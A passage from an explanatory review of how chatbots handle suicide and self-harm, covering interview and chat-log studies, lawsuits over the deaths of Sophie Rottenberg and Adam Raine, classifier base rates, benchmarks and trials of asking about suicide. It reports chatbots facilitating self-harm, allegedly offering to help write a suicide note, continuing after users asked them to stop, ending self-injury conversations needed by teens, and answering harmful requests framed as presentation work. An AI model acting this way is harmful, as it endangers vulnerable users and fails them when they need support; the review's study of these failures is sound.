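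These conversations were with chatbots from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may handle such moments better. Still, teenagers described similar problems in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* (Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 21 Americans aged 14 to 18 who had injured themselves on at least two days in the previous month. Several found chatbots helpful, and one said that ChatGPT was somehow more personable than the 988 helpline. Another had tried several AI therapy products and found that they ended conversations about self-injury when she needed to talk about it. A third wanted specific advice in a very intense moment and was told to confide in a friend or keep a journal.

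Ramirez and colleagues suggest that chatbots may cut these conversations short because safety tests treat self-injury as a sign of imminent suicide. Many of the teenagers saw self-injury as a way of coping, and some said it kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The study cannot show how teenagers in the most danger react, because it excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past three months or had a plan and intended to act on it.

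California's coming rule will require operators to notify a child's linked parent in some emergencies. This might lead teenagers to hide self-injury from chatbots, as several interview participants had hidden theirs from therapists because they feared that their parents would find out. But a parent who learns of an immediate danger may be able to keep a child safe. The interviews do not show how often either would happen.

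Adults in a longer study complained instead that chatbots made it hard to stop. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans over six months who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for emotional support. All 18 gave an initial interview, eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave exit interviews. Some sessions recorded in the diaries lasted four hours. One participant said that a chatbot's continual questions "really made me spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist later resolved the problem. Others told the chatbot to stop, but it replied again.

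A well-timed break reminder might have helped these people. The researchers recommend that chatbots wind down long or repetitive conversations, but they did not test a reminder, and they excluded people in acute distress.

Livia Garofalo and Ranjit Singh, who co-wrote the study, had argued in 2025 for frequent reminders that chatbots are not human. The study's participants already knew this. One man in a romantic relationship with a chatbot persona said he knew he was talking to a machine, yet his heart rate still rose. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that people kept using chatbots despite the risks because they lacked affordable or acceptable alternatives, a problem that disclosure rules are not designed to solve. These findings weaken the case for using reminders to inform people, at least for users like these, but they don't show that reminders are harmful.

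### What chatbots did after suicidal messages

People may misremember a distressing conversation, so chat logs are a useful check on their accounts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The messages came from 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some users came through a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. All 19 logs showed signs of delusional thinking, and at least one of the users had died by suicide.

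The researchers drew up 28 codes, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts", and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. When they checked a sample of 560 labels by hand, the model's labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also read all 81 messages that the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts, and confirmed 69. They may still have missed messages that the model didn't flag, for instance because the user wrote in euphemisms.

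After these 69 messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% (about seven cases). These categories can overlap, since one reply can both acknowledge a feeling and recommend a helpline.

Chatbots often did not give a response that many companies now require of their models. In more than four cases in ten, the analysis found neither discouragement nor a referral. These percentages do not describe chatbot users in general, because the study recruited people who reported harm, and a single user may have written many of the 69 messages.

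The results also do not show how referrals affected users. Moore and colleagues counted referrals together with other attempts to discourage self-harm and did not report whether users who got a referral contacted anyone. Chat logs like these could show whether people changed the subject or left after a helpline message, but finding out whether they were safer would require information about their lives outside the chat.

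After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as they did after other messages. If this holds more widely, a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human will disproportionately reach users who are romantically attached to it, who are among the people critics expect the reminder to hurt.

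### Two deaths and the lawsuits

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how serious her condition was. The friend found the conversations months after her death, and her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the nearly 1,800 pages with NPR.

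ChatGPT recommended the 988 helpline to her, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), but it is unclear whether she contacted it. She died after receiving this referral, which does not show that the referral did harm or that it was useless in the weeks before her death. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a trained person who can assess the risk and get them into care. Suggesting that someone call a helpline does not guarantee that connection.

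Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Mowshowitz judged that Rottenberg died in spite of ChatGPT and not because of it, though the chatbot could have done more. They may differ about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Reiley seems to assume that her daughter would have told a person instead, while Mowshowitz may assume that she would have told nobody. We can't tell from the log which would have happened.

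Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Morrin (2026) reports in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that he had sent or received more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, and that the chatbot allegedly went on to give him harmful information and offer to help him write a suicide note. His parents sued OpenAI, which replied in court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

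Both sides' statements could be true, in which case the chatbot sent many referrals and also undermined them. A referral probably means less when the same chatbot goes on to help with the plan. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. Morrin describes a later OpenAI test of up to 40 turns in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew, while the October version was more stable. The test measured only the replies, so it doesn't show what happened to the people who received them.

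Other families make related allegations. *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a Canadian mother alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide and that OpenAI failed to address dangerous conversations. *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (CBS News) reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) describes a 40-year-old man who had allegedly become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT before he died. These are allegations, and plaintiffs in a lawsuit present the evidence that supports their side.

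They also differ from the claim that a wellbeing message did harm. A family that blames a chatbot for encouraging suicide or fostering dependence would usually have wanted it to interrupt more often or bring in another person, whereas the forum user who complained about hotline prompts wanted fewer interruptions. A company could satisfy the families by making its classifier more sensitive, but this would annoy many more people like the forum user. Better messages could help both groups, but we can't tell from these cases which wording would do that.

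Morrin is cautious about the harm that refusals may do. People who leave psychotherapy early tend to do worse, and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt a crisis line's support. This evidence makes it reasonable to test how chatbots end difficult conversations, but Morrin notes that it does not prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

### How many deaths would happen anyway

With so many users, some would die by suicide soon after using a chatbot even if it had no effect on them. About 720,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2023, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If they died by suicide at the world average, the expected number of deaths each year would be

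1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000.

That would be about 2,000 deaths a week even if the chatbot had no effect. The real number could be much higher or lower, because OpenAI's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health.

If one in a hundred of these people mentioned suicide to the chatbot shortly before they died, more than 1,000 families a year could find a disturbing conversation on a relative's phone or laptop, and many of those conversations would contain a helpline number. Similarly, Freedenthal cites a study in which roughly 10% of Americans who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional within the previous week. Few people would conclude from this that appointments cause suicide, because people often seek help when they are already in danger.

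This arithmetic does not rule out that chatbots contributed to some suicides. By December 2025, Freedenthal had counted 11 suicides publicly linked to chatbots since March 2023, far fewer than coincidence alone could produce. But that count includes only deaths where someone found the conversation and made it public. Rottenberg's family learned of her conversation with a chatbot only because a friend asked to see her laptop.

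Counting such cases could not reveal a modest effect either. If chatbots raised the risk of suicide by 1% across all 1.2 billion users, about 1,080 more people would die each year, and a 1% reduction would save about as many. Individual stories could look the same in both situations, and the news would mostly omit people whom a message saved because there would be no death to report.

A well-documented case can still show that a particular sequence of events is possible. A.D. started censoring himself after a safety message, and Rottenberg died after a chatbot had recommended a helpline. These cases show that a referral is not always harmless, and not always enough, and they can help researchers decide what to measure. They can't be used to estimate how often a message harms or protects people, or which effect is larger. To find that out, researchers need to compare people who died with similar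 people who did not, or compare times when the same person got a message with times when they did not.

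## How well systems judge who is at risk

When a classifier misjudges risk, some people get a crisis referral they do not need, and others who need one do not get it. False alarms also make the effect of these messages harder to detect in any experiment, because if most recipients were never in danger, even a very effective message will barely change the average outcome.

### Why most alarms can be false

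Three numbers measure how accurately a classifier identifies people at risk. *Sensitivity* is the share of people at risk whom it flags. *Specificity* is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are at risk, and it depends heavily on how common the risk is among the people screened.

Take 100,000 users in one week. Suppose that 0.15% of them, or 150, are at risk, in the sense that they write something suggesting suicidal planning or intent. That is the share OpenAI estimated in 2025. Now suppose that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, figures chosen only for illustration. It flags 135 of the 150 and misses 15. It also flags 1% of the other 99,850 users, which is about 999 people. The positive predictive value is

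135 / (135 + 999) = 12%.

The classifier wrongly flags about seven people for every one it flags correctly. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, it would wrongly flag about 12 million people a week and miss 180,000 who were at risk.

A much larger share of flags is right if the classifier screens only users who have already mentioned suicide. Suppose that 20% of them are at risk now, and that the rest are students, novelists, bereaved relatives and people worried about a friend. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 96% of the flags would be right. Specificity would be lower in this group, however, because a classifier is much more likely to mistake a bereaved relative for someone at risk than to make that mistake about a programmer. If it fell to 80%, only about half of the flags would be right.

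| Who is screened | Share at risk | Specificity | Flagged rightly | Flagged wrongly | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 users of any kind | 0.15% | 99% | 135 | 999 | 12% |
| 1,000 users who mentioned suicide | 20% | 99% | 180 | 8 | 96% |
| 1,000 users who mentioned suicide | 20% | 80% | 180 | 160 | 53% |

Screening only this group also means missing everyone who never uses the word, including people who have learned to avoid it.

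Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the system does after it flags someone. Most people can ignore an unnecessary banner, but a mistaken call to a parent, which California's coming rule could lead to, may do lasting damage at home. A company can reduce false alarms by raising the score needed to trigger a flag, but it will miss more people at risk. It could reasonably set a low threshold for showing a banner and a much higher one for calling a parent.

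### Predicting an attempt and recognising a statement

Recognising an alarming statement is much easier than predicting who will harm themselves. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of algorithms that attempt this prediction, mostly using health records and insurance data. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm.

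In cohort studies, the algorithms for predicting suicide had an average sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%, so they classed more than half of the people who later died by suicide as low risk. Only about 6% of the people they flagged died by suicide. For self-harm, the sensitivity was 46%, and 17% of the people flagged went on to harm themselves. Sensitivity reached 82% in studies that compared people known to have self-harmed with selected controls, but that design tends to exaggerate accuracy. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

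They also calculated how likely the outcome would be for flagged people in different populations if a flag multiplied the odds by ten, slightly more than the average for the algorithms they reviewed. In the general population, about one flagged person in 1,000 would die by suicide within a year. Among people who had just left hospital after self-harm, 66% of those flagged would harm themselves again within a year. The imaginary classifier above multiplies the odds by 90, which would be extraordinary for a prediction of future behaviour.

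Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They want hospitals to offer an assessment and effective aftercare to every patient who has self-harmed. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They found 167 models. Researchers had tested only 14 of them on new data, but five of those predicted well. They also cite the argument that services with limited resources must judge risk somehow, and that without a model they rely on a clinician's subjective judgment.

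Hospital beds are rationed because they are scarce, but a banner costs almost nothing to show, so scarcity is a poor reason to limit who sees it. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which following up patients could be worth the cost even if the test caught only 17% of cases, at a specificity of 95%. Poor prediction may therefore be tolerable for a cheap message, as long as the message does not hurt the people who did not need it, which nobody has established for wellbeing messages.

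A chatbot's classifier has one advantage over a hospital algorithm, which is that it can analyze what a person is writing at that moment. But a correct flag does not show that the person will attempt suicide, and the classifier cannot flag people who keep their suicidal thoughts to themselves.

### Explicit and indirect signals

Recent chatbots respond much better to explicit statements than older ones did. On 31 August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations using 157 artificial users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours that the researchers defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make the artificial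 users more lifelike.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often. Most of the remaining problems arose when a user presented the danger as a task. Recent models still helped with a story about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), replies increasingly combined such help with advice to seek support. Those replies would pass an audit that only checked for a helpline number.

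*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. Several were reliable when a crisis was explicit, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. Axios reported in *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* that the company Mpathic found the same pattern in 300 clinician-written role plays of 10 to 15 turns. The leading AI companies pay Mpathic for advice, so it has an interest both in finding faults and in staying on good terms with its clients.

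Chatbots also missed signs of risk when testers posed as teenagers. Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that rates technology for families, described "missed breadcrumbs", clear signs of a crisis that the chatbots failed to put together. Products designed for mental health can miss plainer signs. In tests for Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, an app called Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal ideation "Risk Level: None". A school counsellor relying on the app's dashboard might not have known that a student was in danger.

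Many people at risk of suicide never say so directly, but a classifier that responds to hints will also flag more people who are only tired or sad.

Most of these tests also bypass the product that people use. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) points out that researchers usually query a model directly through the developer interface, so they don't test the instructions and engagement features that a companion app adds. Transluce had special access to compare the developer interface with the consumer app for some products, and found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners. For those products, the banner may be the main protection that a test through the developer interface misses.

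Tests of milder messages are rarer. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) observes that most evaluations focus on emergencies rather than everyday stress and relationship problems. Break reminders and comments on mood mostly reach people with these everyday problems. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes an audit of slower harms that used 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots. It found that the chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns linked to conditions such as depression and mania.

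### Recognising a crisis and responding badly

A model can recognise a crisis and still write a poor message. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one action the clinicians specified, such as naming the right crisis service, in 35.3% of conversations. *K-Bench* (2026) found that leading models assessed several kinds of risk consistently, while weaker ones often failed to explore risk.

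Less capable or more playful products seem to do worse. In a study that Science News covered in *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, general-purpose chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to suitable resources in about 25% of conversations. Companion chatbots scored lower on all five measures, including referral.

A model may also recognise more danger while becoming less willing to talk about it. Judd, Vaz and colleagues recruited 43 American therapists and trainees for *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026), a collaboration between Sentio University and UL Research Institutes. Each played several fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one at a time. The participants worded each disclosure themselves and rated the reply. All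 829 rated replies came from OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in April 2025.

The model almost always expressed empathy and urged the client to seek support, but it named a specific service in only 41% of replies and invited the client to say more in 14%. By the seventh disclosure, it was only 16% as likely to offer that invitation as at the first. Over the same turns it became more likely to acknowledge the risk, so a better detector would not fix the decline in invitations.

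Judd and colleagues worry that users would feel dismissed or abandoned, the rejection pathway that some interviewees have described. The study covers only one model, now old, and only one person rated each reply. The therapists were role-playing, so their ratings cannot show how a suicidal person would have felt.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Studies of real conversations avoid some of these problems. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, from users who had agreed to research use. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The chatbot can offer crisis resources in its replies, and as a second layer of protection, a separate classifier can show a banner.

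The researchers had a language model read every conversation four times and flag possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinical psychologists then reviewed flagged conversations that Ash's classifier had missed. In 10,000 conversations from September 2025, the language model flagged 576, and the classifier had caught 300 of them. The psychologists found real risk in 45 of the remaining 276. Ash had given crisis resources in 42 of those 45, and the other three involved self-injury without suicidal thoughts. In 10,000 conversations from December, the classifier had missed 35 with real risk, and Ash had given resources in all of them. The December review used a stricter rule for which conversations to check, which may partly explain why it found no conversations with real risk where Ash had failed to give resources.

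Overall, the classifier caught 456 flagged conversations and missed 80 that the psychologists confirmed. Even if all 456 were genuine, its sensitivity among the flagged conversations was at most

456 / (456 + 80) = 85%.

The chatbot, Ash, made up for nearly all of the classifier's misses. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but Ash interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. The three misses that Ash did not make up for amount to 0.38% of the 800 flagged conversations. Stamatis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because psychologists did not read the conversations that the language model never flagged.

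Ash did worse on benchmarks. It gave harmful answers to 0.4% of one set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and to 10% when a follow-up claimed that the request was for a presentation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 29% and 23%, respectively. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can misjudge how a system performs in use. That is plausible, since few users write like testers trying to break the product. But the comparison is uneven, because the benchmarks tested Ash without its classifier and counted dangerous information, whereas the audit counted missing crisis resources. A chatbot could give a harmful answer and still pass the audit if it included a helpline number.

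The audit did not measure false alarms either, but one benchmark provides indirect evidence of them. Ash directly answered only about 5% of the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate. Three versions of GPT-5 answered all of them. A student or a worried friend who asks Ash a factual question may well get a message meant for someone in crisis.

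One of the three failures shows that an audit's score can differ widely from a user's experience. Ash helped a user with an urge to self-harm to calm down but gave no helpline number, so the psychologists counted a miss. The user later commented that the conversation had made the urge go away. The 77 conversations in which Ash made up for the classifier counted as successes because they contained crisis resources, whether or not anyone used them. The researchers did not follow the users to find out who called a helpline or who later harmed themselves.

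## Whether asking about or tracking distress does harm

A comment on mood brings up distress, and a crisis banner brings up suicide, sometimes with people who had not been thinking about it. Many professionals fear that mentioning suicide gives people the idea. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a survey in which 65% of research ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk. Some of the cancer clinicians interviewed for *Practitioners’ perspective* had the same worry about their patients. One avoided asking altogether and expected to feel to blame if the question triggered something.

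### Asking once

Madelyn Gould, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, led the best-known test of whether asking about suicide does harm, *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005). "Iatrogenic" means caused by the intervention. The researchers gave a mental health survey to 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. They randomly chose which classes got a version with questions about suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Two days later, every student answered a second survey that included suicide questions.

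In the second survey, 4.7% of the students who had been asked about suicide in the first reported suicidal thoughts since then, compared with 3.9% of the others. Average distress right after the first survey was also similar, at 5.5 and 5.1 on a scale from −12 to 60. Students who had previously attempted suicide appeared less suicidal if the first survey had asked about suicide. Among 544 students with raised depressive symptoms, 18.9% of those asked reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 23.8% of those not asked. Gould told Psychiatric News that being asked may have been a relief.

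The overall difference of 0.8 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The published P value implies a rough 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, from about 1.5 points fewer students with suicidal thoughts to about 3 points more. A large effect over two days is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a small one. A school can accept that uncertainty because screening also finds students who need help, but a company that messages millions of people has more reason to care whether one recipient in 200 is worse off.

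A British trial, *Impact of screening for risk of suicide* (2011), followed adults for longer. It randomly assigned 443 general practice patients with signs of depression to be asked about either suicidal thoughts or health and lifestyle. Ten to 14 days later, the odds of feeling that life was not worth living were 12% lower in the group asked about suicide. The confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 18% higher, so this trial too found no clear effect in either direction.

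Reviews that pool such studies reach similar conclusions. DeCou and Schumann's *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) combined 13 articles and found no significant harm. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues later pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who were not, and found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-injury without suicidal intent, or distress. They said that settling the question would take more trials with a low risk of bias.

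*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) suggests that asking has a small benefit. Across 18 studies, suicidal thoughts fell by about an eighth of a standard deviation after people encountered suicide-related content, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were 29% lower. The fall in suicidal thoughts is weak evidence that asking helps, because it comes from before-and-after comparisons, and people who join a study at a bad time often improve anyway.

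An average can also hide opposite reactions. In *Is suicide assessment harmful to participants?*, Harris and Goh randomised 259 people to answer either intensive questions about suicide and death or a quality-of-life questionnaire. The groups did not differ overall, but about 24% of people reacted negatively and 20% positively.

### Asking several times a day

A chatbot's scheduled check-ins resemble *ecological momentary assessment*, a research method in which a phone prompts people to report how they feel, often several times a day. The strongest study of whether this does harm is a randomised trial, *Does assessing suicidality frequently and repeatedly cause harm?* (Law, Furr and colleagues, 2015). It assigned 282 adults, many with borderline personality disorder, to groups that were or were not asked repeatedly about suicide, and found little evidence that the questions led to suicidal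 thoughts or behaviour. A few negative effects reached or approached statistical significance, but they were temporary and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Law and colleagues still advised telling participants about possible risks.

Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, followed 82 people in the Netherlands who had recently had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. An app prompted them four times a day for three weeks. Their ratings of suicidal thoughts neither rose nor fell. Afterwards, 58 of them answered questions about the experience, and most found it positive. But ten said the prompts had triggered suicidal thoughts, and six said the prompts had made such thoughts worse. People with post-traumatic stress disorder or more borderline personality traits were more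 likely to report that the prompts triggered suicidal thoughts. Those who started the study with more severe symptoms were more likely to report that the prompts made such thoughts worse.

The ratings of the ten people who reported triggering did not rise over the three weeks either. They may have misremembered, or the effect may have been too brief for the analysis to detect. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues, 2026) makes the second explanation plausible. It reports interviews with 16 people in Germany who had answered phone surveys for up to six months after a hospital stay for a suicidal crisis or attempt. Some said the questions had occasionally intensified or started suicidal thoughts. One recalled not having thought about suicide until the questions arrived. These effects faded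 within a few hours, and nobody linked the surveys to a plan or an attempt.

A brief rise after some prompts would hardly show up in a three-week trend. Participants who answered fewer surveys also reported such reactions more often. If people who find the questions upsetting tend to ignore them, the data will come mostly from people who find them tolerable.

Other interviewees felt less alone because of the surveys. One, who had no outpatient therapist, took comfort in knowing that the people who made the app were somewhere out there. This fits the idea that a message helps when the recipient believes there are real people behind it. These participants had good reason to believe this because they had met the research team in hospital.

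Studies of younger people have found similar averages. *Asking preadolescents about suicide* (2026) screened 192 children aged 8 to 12 by text or email for a year, weekly if they had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour and monthly if they did not. Suicidal thoughts did not increase in either group. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) questioned 83 adolescent and young adult outpatients in China three times a day for two or four weeks. Their suicidal thoughts became slightly less severe on average, though the trend varied between individuals. One patient said filling in the questionnaire may have amplified negative emotions, and two felt watched.

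### Who took part, and what they left out

These samples leave out many of the people a chatbot reaches. Kivelä and colleagues excluded people with bipolar disorder, psychosis or severe substance dependence. Of the 209 people who signed up, only 90 came to the first interview. Chen and colleagues excluded anyone a psychiatrist judged to need immediate intensive treatment for suicide risk.

The participants also had protection that chatbot users lack. Everyone in the Dutch study wrote a personal safety plan with a researcher, and the team informed their doctors. If someone stopped answering for 72 hours, a researcher phoned them. In the Chinese study, a high rating alerted the investigators, who got in touch within 15 minutes and contacted a parent if the patient did not respond. This support, rather than the questions, might explain the fall in suicidal thoughts in the Chinese study.

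It might also be partly an illusion, because people who know that a high rating brings a call can lower their ratings. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Knorr and Ammerman (2025) measured how often this happens among 94 American adults who had answered three surveys a day for 30 days. Anyone who rated a wish to die or thoughts of taking their life at 3 or more out of 5 could expect the team to contact them within 12 hours. Of the 81 people who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) said they had hidden or understated them at least once.

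Most participants who had considered under-reporting did not want the researchers to contact them. About half feared that emergency services would come to check on them, although the team had explained that survey answers alone would not lead to this. Under-reporting is a less likely explanation for the flat ratings in the Dutch study, because its researchers told participants that nobody would read their answers as they came in.

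Knorr and Ammerman's app also showed a reminder of crisis resources whenever someone reported even mild suicidal thoughts, much as a chatbot's banner does. One participant said the reminder of the 988 helpline deterred them from being completely honest because of bad past experiences. But seven of the 43 people who suggested how to make honest reporting easier said that information about resources encouraged it. Only four of the 94 participants decided on their own to use a crisis resource during the study.

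The calls had mixed results. When people had been feeling more suicidal than usual, their next score, on a scale from 4 to 20, was 0.27 points lower if they had completed a call than if they had not. But after good or average moods, people felt less cheerful at the next survey if they had had a call in between. Participants could decline the calls, so those who accepted may have differed from those who refused.

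### When attention to distress backfired

School programmes provide stronger evidence that well-meant attention to feelings can do harm. The British MYRIAD trial randomised 85 schools, with 8,376 pupils aged 11 to 14, to mindfulness lessons or their usual teaching (*Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials*). Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*, found that the lessons were no better than usual teaching at reducing the risk of depression or improving wellbeing. *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues, 2022) found that, in the same trial, pupils already at high risk of mental health problems reported more depression and lower wellbeing if their school had taught mindfulness.

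The Australian programme WISE Teens used eight weekly lessons of about 50 minutes to teach skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that helps people tolerate distress and manage strong emotions. MDedge reports that researchers assigned 598 pupils, aged around 13, to the lessons and 566 to a comparison group. Depression and anxiety increased among those who took the lessons. Most of the harm faded within months, but according to an account quoted by Mad in America, these pupils still reported poorer relationships with their parents six months later.

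The WISE Teens study did not randomise pupils, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On its *WISE Teens* page, the US government's Prevention Services Clearinghouse gives the study its lowest design rating. Longer programmes of this kind have had better results in some studies, according to The Mental Elf, although others found no benefit. A short course might teach children to notice distress without giving them enough practice at handling it. If so, a single sentence from a chatbot could have the same weakness.

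In 2023, the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed a broader explanation, which they called the *prevalence inflation hypothesis*. They accept that awareness campaigns help some people recognise a real disorder, but suggest that others start to interpret ordinary distress as a disorder, and that the label can then change how they see themselves and behave. A teenager who decides that nervousness before a party is an anxiety disorder may stop going to parties, which makes the next one more frightening. Foulkes and Andrews presented this as a hypothesis to test. The school trials are compatible with it but did not establish that labelling caused the harm. Some pupils may simply have found the lessons unpleasant, or dwelt on problems they had been able to ignore.

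These results need not conflict with the trials of asking about suicide. Gould's students answered only a few questions, whereas the school programmes spent weeks teaching pupils a particular way to examine their feelings. The outcomes also differ, and an intervention could increase everyday sadness without affecting suicidal thoughts, or the reverse.

Public messages are closer in length to a chatbot's. Bonnie Klimes-Dougan, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, led several experiments that randomly assigned students to see simulated suicide-prevention billboards or a television advertisement. In the early experiments, the billboard lacked some of the advertisement's benefits, and some results suggested that it made students less favourable towards seeking help. A later experiment compared two billboards with the same supporting text but different headlines. Students who saw the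 headline about stopping depression from taking another life had somewhat more favourable attitudes than those who saw the headline about suicide. Changing one line can therefore affect attitudes, but these experiments measured them soon after a single viewing, and nobody knows whether the students would have acted on them.

Feedback on recorded moods has mixed results too. In a Dutch trial published in 2014, Ingrid Kramer and colleagues asked people in treatment for depression to record their moods and activities. Those who also got weekly feedback on what they were doing when they felt well improved more than the comparison group. A later Dutch trial found no added benefit from a month of recording with weekly feedback. Both trials tested feedback alongside treatment, and in Kramer's trial a person gave it face to face. In Kivelä and colleagues' study, 76 participants went through a report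 on their own data with a researcher. On a questionnaire after that meeting, participants reported slightly fewer suicidal thoughts than at the start of the study, but without a comparison group, the study can't show that the report caused the decrease.

### From a researcher's question to a machine's message

Asking someone directly about suicide does not usually plant the idea. This finding carries over to chatbots better than the others do, because the feared harm would come from the words, and a chatbot can ask in the same words as a survey. Companies therefore have little reason to make chatbots avoid the subject with someone who already sounds suicidal. Asking also provides information that guessing does not. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* tested software that used people's writing to assess whether they needed support. The software tended to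 miss suicidal thoughts, and adding an explicit question about them made its assessments significantly more accurate.

A question about suicide can mean something different when it comes from a chatbot rather than a survey. In Gould's trial, everybody in a class got the same survey, so no student had reason to feel singled out. A chatbot that asks about suicide after a particular message implies that something in the message looked suicidal. The question may feel attentive to someone who was hinting at suicide, but it may insult someone who was complaining about their job.

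The evidence gives much less support for telling people, unasked, that they seem distressed than for asking them. A question lets people describe their own state, but a message such as "you seem distressed" may be wrong. Someone who was merely tired may be annoyed by it or may believe it, and Foulkes and Andrews are concerned about the second possibility. Mistakes could be frequent, because most of the people a classifier flags may not be at risk. None of the trials of asking about suicide gave participants a wrong verdict about themselves, so their reassuring results do not cover this case.

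The phone surveys closely resemble scheduled check-ins in form but not in setting. They suggest that most adults can tolerate frequent prompts when they have chosen to receive them, know what they will be asked and have a plan for a crisis. They also suggest that some people, possibly those with the most severe symptoms, will react badly for a few hours. An app that sends check-ins by default would reach many people who never chose them. If a user stops responding, the app may send another prompt, whereas Kivelä and colleagues phoned the participant.

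Reminders to take a break, or that the user is not talking to a human, don't include questions about distress, so this research has little bearing on them unless they also comment on how the user seems.

The tendency to hide suicidal thoughts probably carries over to automated messages, because it depends on what people expect to happen after they disclose them. A banner users can ignore should cause less concealment than a phone call from a stranger. A message to a parent, which California will require in some emergencies, could cause more, particularly since younger participants in Knorr and Ammerman's study were more likely to hide or understate their thoughts. Telling teenagers that the rule covers only imminent threats may not reassure them, since a similar explanation failed to reassure many of those participants.

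## Short experiments with automated prompts

Even if asking about suicide does little harm, an automated message may not help. A few research teams have tested prompts by giving people different versions and recording what they did, or said they did, over the next minutes, hours or weeks. Two randomised trials with people in distress tested the idea that people who ignore a helpline number often have a specific reason, and that software can ask what it is and respond to it.

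### The Koko trial

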